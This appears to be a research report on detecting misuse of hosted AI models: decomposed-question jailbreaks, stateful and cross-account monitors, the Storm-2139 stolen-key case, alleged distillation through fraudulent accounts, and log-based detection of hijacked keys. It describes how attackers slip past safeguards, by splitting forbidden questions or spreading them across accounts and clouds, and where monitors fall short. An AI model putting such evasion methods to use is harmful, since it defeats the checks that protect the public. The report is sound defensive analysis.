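*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a record of earlier conversations helps detect misuse. The researchers wrote 50 difficult biology questions, and some cybersecurity questions, that safety-trained models usually refuse. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the questions when asked directly, but 48% of the smaller questions the researchers had divided them into.

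The researchers then used Llama Guard 3, a classifier that anyone can download, to separate pieces of forbidden questions from pieces of permitted ones. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Llama Guard scored 0.60 when given one prompt at a time. After training on examples from the same test, it scored 0.76.

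Next they gave the detector a memory. Here is how it worked:

1. The classifier scored every prompt a user sent.
2. The system kept the 30 prompts with the highest scores, out of a history of up to 400.
3. When the user sent a new prompt, a language model read the saved ones together and decided whether the user was harmful.
4. If it decided that the user was harmful, the system refused any further requests.

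The memory raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the specially trained Llama Guard. The benefit of keeping a record across conversations therefore depended heavily on the model used.

The memory was also much smaller than the 30-day log that Anthropic requires. It kept only each user's 30 highest-scoring prompts, which is 7.5% of the total for a user with 400. It would still store some innocent text, because it kept prompts from harmless users too. But it could keep a suspicious prompt for more than a month if no higher-scoring ones displaced it, whereas a 30-day log deletes every prompt after 30 days, however suspicious. A host looking for slow attacks might do better to keep a small selection of prompts for longer.

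The experiment compared one prompt with 30 saved prompts, so it doesn't show whether 30 saved scores would have worked nearly as well. A customer who objects to stored text would care most about that comparison.

The test was harder than the insurer's situation in one respect, because the permitted questions covered similar scientific subjects to the forbidden ones, while questions about network intrusion would stand out among insurance claims. It was easier in another, because Brown and colleagues assumed that the provider could trace each prompt to an individual user. A cloud host sees the insurer's account, which may carry questions from thousands of policyholders, so the 30 most suspicious prompts could come from 30 different people.

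The insurer knows which policyholder was signed in, so it could keep a separate memory for each one. This is a good reason for the customer to do the monitoring, provided the customer isn't the one misusing the model. A host could do the same only if the customer sent it a stable identifier for each user, as Google allows for Gemini.

A monitor may not recognise the plan even when it has all the requests together. Brown and colleagues cite a man who detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, all of which a sport shooter might also ask.

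Detection became less reliable when harmful prompts made up a smaller share of a user's history. Determined attackers could raise the false-positive rate of every classifier in the test.

### Many accounts at once

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor designed to detect harmful cybersecurity tasks split across several accounts. The monitor groups similar conversations from different users as they arrive and passes only the rare suspicious group to a language model, which reads the conversations together. It caught more of these attacks, and caught them earlier, than a comparable monitor that read each conversation separately. It added almost no delay for most traffic.

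Although the monitor works in real time, it has to keep some record of earlier requests to connect them with new ones, and the language model needs at least part of the earlier text or a summary of it. The method could reduce how much a host stores and for how long, but it wouldn't comply with a rule that forbids storing any content.

The monitor's developers acknowledge that someone who works hard enough to disguise a task can still hide evidence and complete part of it.

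*TwinGate* (2026) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which the host can't tell which requests come from the same user. Its detector caught more split tasks than Llama Guard 3 at the same false-positive rate. Another monitor in the comparison, which reads a window of requests, wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless traffic, a rate *TwinGate* calls practically unusable. The Oxford benchmark allowed roughly the same rate, which is another reason not to expect its 96% catch rate in a live service.

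AWS, Google and Microsoft could each try such methods on their own clouds, but they would still miss an attack spread across clouds unless they shared text or data computed from it.

### Records that leave out the text

A host can keep some useful signals without keeping readable prompts. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for several near-copies of prompts that a system has already refused, and for sudden changes in a session's purpose, such as a move from general questions to running code or opening sensitive data.

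A host can spot a change of purpose with only a label and a time for each request. If an insurer's claims assistant gets 300 requests labelled "insurance question" every day and then 40 labelled "network scanning" at two in the morning, the labels alone justify a call to the insurer. Labels would be much less useful for a company that tests other companies' security, because network scanning is its normal work. Someone would have to read the requests to see whether the target had agreed to the test.

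A host cannot find near-copies of a prompt from a label alone, but it may not need to store the original text. It could compare numerical embeddings or hashed fragments of the text instead. Both can reveal something about the prompt, so a customer whose policy forbids storing content would have to decide whether the policy also forbids storing these.

Companies can also group similar requests and have a model describe each group, so analysts read the descriptions instead of the conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) reproduces instructions for a model that does this. The model must write two sentences about the group and give it a name of at most ten words, such as "Generate blog spam for gambling websites". The model must also be specific and assume neither good nor bad faith.

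A description like this could tell a developer that spam is a growing problem without revealing anyone's prompt. It wouldn't identify the people responsible unless the host also kept a list of the accounts in each group. One person's ten requests might also go unnoticed in a larger group of ordinary programming questions. The descriptions aren't automatically private either. *CLIOPATRA* is about extracting private information from such summaries, and a model told to be specific could easily include a detail that identifies a patient or a company.

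Mistakes are harder to correct when the record doesn't include the text. A reviewer with only the labels would see a worrying pattern but nothing to explain it. This is consistent with Microsoft's warning that detection may be less accurate without human review.

### Stolen keys on Azure OpenAI

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' access keys to create prohibited images on Azure OpenAI. It found that the keys had been stolen from several companies, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025) accuses a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 of using Azure to produce thousands of harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities made without their consent.

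Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, about five months after the discovery. On 27 February 2025 it named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft doesn't say when the misuse began, so outsiders can't tell how long it went unnoticed.

Microsoft also doesn't say which record first alerted it. The investigation could have started with its classifiers, its search for patterns of abuse, the 30-day store of all prompts and outputs that it still kept at the time, or a customer's complaint about its bill.

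Evidence about content seems to have mattered later. Microsoft distinguishes four users who allegedly made harmful images from three who got into the service but did not appear to make any, which it could hardly have done from billing records. It might have used prompts, images or filter results stored by Azure, but the defendants' own system also saved images and logged prompts, so the evidence may have come from there instead.

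The names seem to have come largely from other sources. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) explains that the first lawsuit helped the company learn more about the group. After a court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, members began to blame one another. Some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers. A prompt log can show what someone using a stolen key asked for, but it seldom contains that person's name.

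The scale of the misuse is uncertain beyond the "thousands" of images. According to one email to the lawyers, a single service run by the group had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft published the email but did not confirm the number.

According to the complaint, one defendant also had a version of the software for Google Cloud, along with what appeared to be stolen Google keys. Microsoft lists OpenAI among the companies the defendants targeted, but doesn't say in its account of the discovery when OpenAI learned of the misuse or whether OpenAI received any of the content.

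If one of the stolen keys had belonged to a customer with modified abuse monitoring, Microsoft would have had more trouble showing a court what the thieves made.

### Copying Claude through 24,000 accounts

The largest recorded case of misuse involves copying a model's abilities rather than producing forbidden content. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

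| Company accused | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Coordinated timing, shared payment methods and request metadata |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure and timing that matched its product plans |

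Anthropic also compared network addresses, and in some cases other companies reported seeing the same actors on their platforms. Almost all of this evidence about who was responsible comes from access and payment records, which a host can keep even under zero data retention (ZDR).

Anthropic relied more on content to work out what the accounts were doing. It noticed that the prompts were unusually repetitive and concentrated on a few of Claude's abilities. Its example is a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which any business might send. The prompt became suspicious because tens of thousands of variations arrived through hundreds of accounts. To find that pattern, Anthropic needed the text or something computed from it, such as a fingerprint that would match similar prompts.

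Anthropic had to compare accounts because monitoring each one separately would probably have missed much of the activity. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which could be normal use for a small business, although some accounts must have been far busier than others.

The accounts were spread across Anthropic's own platform and third-party clouds. Anthropic doesn't name the clouds or say how many of the exchanges went through them, so it's unclear whether the accounts used Bedrock, Google's cloud or Microsoft's. It also doesn't say whether it read any prompts from those clouds or relied on information from the hosts. Under the rules AWS still published in early June, Anthropic would not have received the text of any exchanges on Bedrock.

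Anthropic says it now shares technical indicators with cloud providers and other AI companies. An indicator could be a network address or a payment detail, which one company can pass to another without disclosing a customer's prompts. Sharing indicators is the most promising way to connect accounts on different clouds, and it doesn't depend on storing text for 30 days.

Anthropic does not say when it detected any of the three, except that it detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. By then the total may already have been in the millions.

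These are Anthropic's accusations against competitors, and it published summaries of the evidence rather than the records. The case also doesn't show that Anthropic could have detected the alleged misuse without stored content, because it was probably keeping most direct customers' conversations for 30 days at the time.

### What a hijacked customer can see

A customer whose account has been hijacked can often notice it without any record of the prompts. AWS's *Resource Hijacking*, last modified on 30 May 2025, describes intruders who use or sell access to models on Bedrock while the customer pays. It points customers to three kinds of evidence:

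- CloudTrail, AWS's record of actions in an account, lists each call to a model and the identity that made it. Customers can look back 90 days without setting anything up.
- GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, looks for unusual use of models.
- CloudTrail also records any request to raise the account's usage limits, which an intruder may make in order to send more prompts.

The insurer's claims assistant, for example, normally calls one model from one identity. If CloudTrail shows another identity calling a different model 5,000 times in one night, the insurer can cancel that identity's access without seeing the prompts. But CloudTrail classes model calls as read-only, so a search limited to actions that change the account won't show them.

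Only invocation logging would record what the intruder produced, and AWS notes that intruders don't commonly turn it on themselves. If the police or a regulator asked, the insurer could prove that someone had used its account, but without that log it couldn't show whether the person had written malware or something harmless.

Azure's default logs leave a similar gap. In *Artificial authentication*, Graeber examined log entries from October 2024 for the security firm Red Canary. The entries contained the type of operation, the model, the size of the request and answer, and part of the caller's network address, but not the text of the request or answer. If the caller used an access key, as the Storm-2139 defendants allegedly did, the entry also omitted the caller's identity.

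Graeber suggests a way to find stolen keys by comparing two access logs. A company stores its key in Azure Key Vault, a service for holding secrets, and its software fetches the key from there. Each legitimate model call should then have a matching entry in the vault's log. A call without one may come from someone with a copy of the key. The company can run this check without reading or storing prompts.

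Graeber recommends the API Management gateway for recording the text itself. It can record up to 8,192 bytes of each request, so it would capture less than half of a 20-kilobyte one. It can also record whether Azure's safety filter ran, which would help a company notice calls that bypassed the filter.

AWS and Graeber explain what the records would show, but not how often hijacking happens. Graeber cites a real example from the security firm Permiso, whose report *When AI Gets Hijacked* describes intruders who used hosted models for "dark roleplaying". Customers also have a strong reason to notice this misuse, because they are billed for it.

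### Whether investigators needed the stored text

Whether investigators need stored traffic depends on the stage of the investigation. Access and billing records are often enough to notice a stolen key, because the thief's use differs from the customer's. They are also the best evidence for linking accounts and finding the people behind them. Investigators need information about content to establish what someone made, and they need at least a fingerprint of each prompt to recognise thousands of similar ones.

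Neither the Microsoft case nor the Anthropic case shows that a 30-day store of all traffic was essential. Neither company has said that it found the misuse by searching older text, or that real-time checks would have missed it. But the cases don't show that ZDR would have been enough either, because Microsoft was storing prompts in 2024 and Anthropic was probably storing most of its direct customers' traffic.

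The research supports keeping some record more strongly than the incidents do. Brown and colleagues found that detection clearly improved when a capable model could read a user's earlier prompts, and the monitor that grouped conversations across accounts did better than one that read them separately. These experiments support Anthropic's claim that some misuse is visible only across requests. They don't support a 30-day retention period in particular, or storing every prompt, since one of the successful designs kept only 30 prompts per user.

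The recorded cases are also a biased sample, because undetected misuse is never reported. Storm-2139 made thousands of images with other companies' keys, and the accounts that copied Claude sent millions of prompts. Both operations were large enough to leave traces in many kinds of records. A person who pays for their own account and sends five harmless-looking requests in a month would leave an ordinary bill and access log. If that person used Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock, AWS would have no text to re-examine when a better detector became available.
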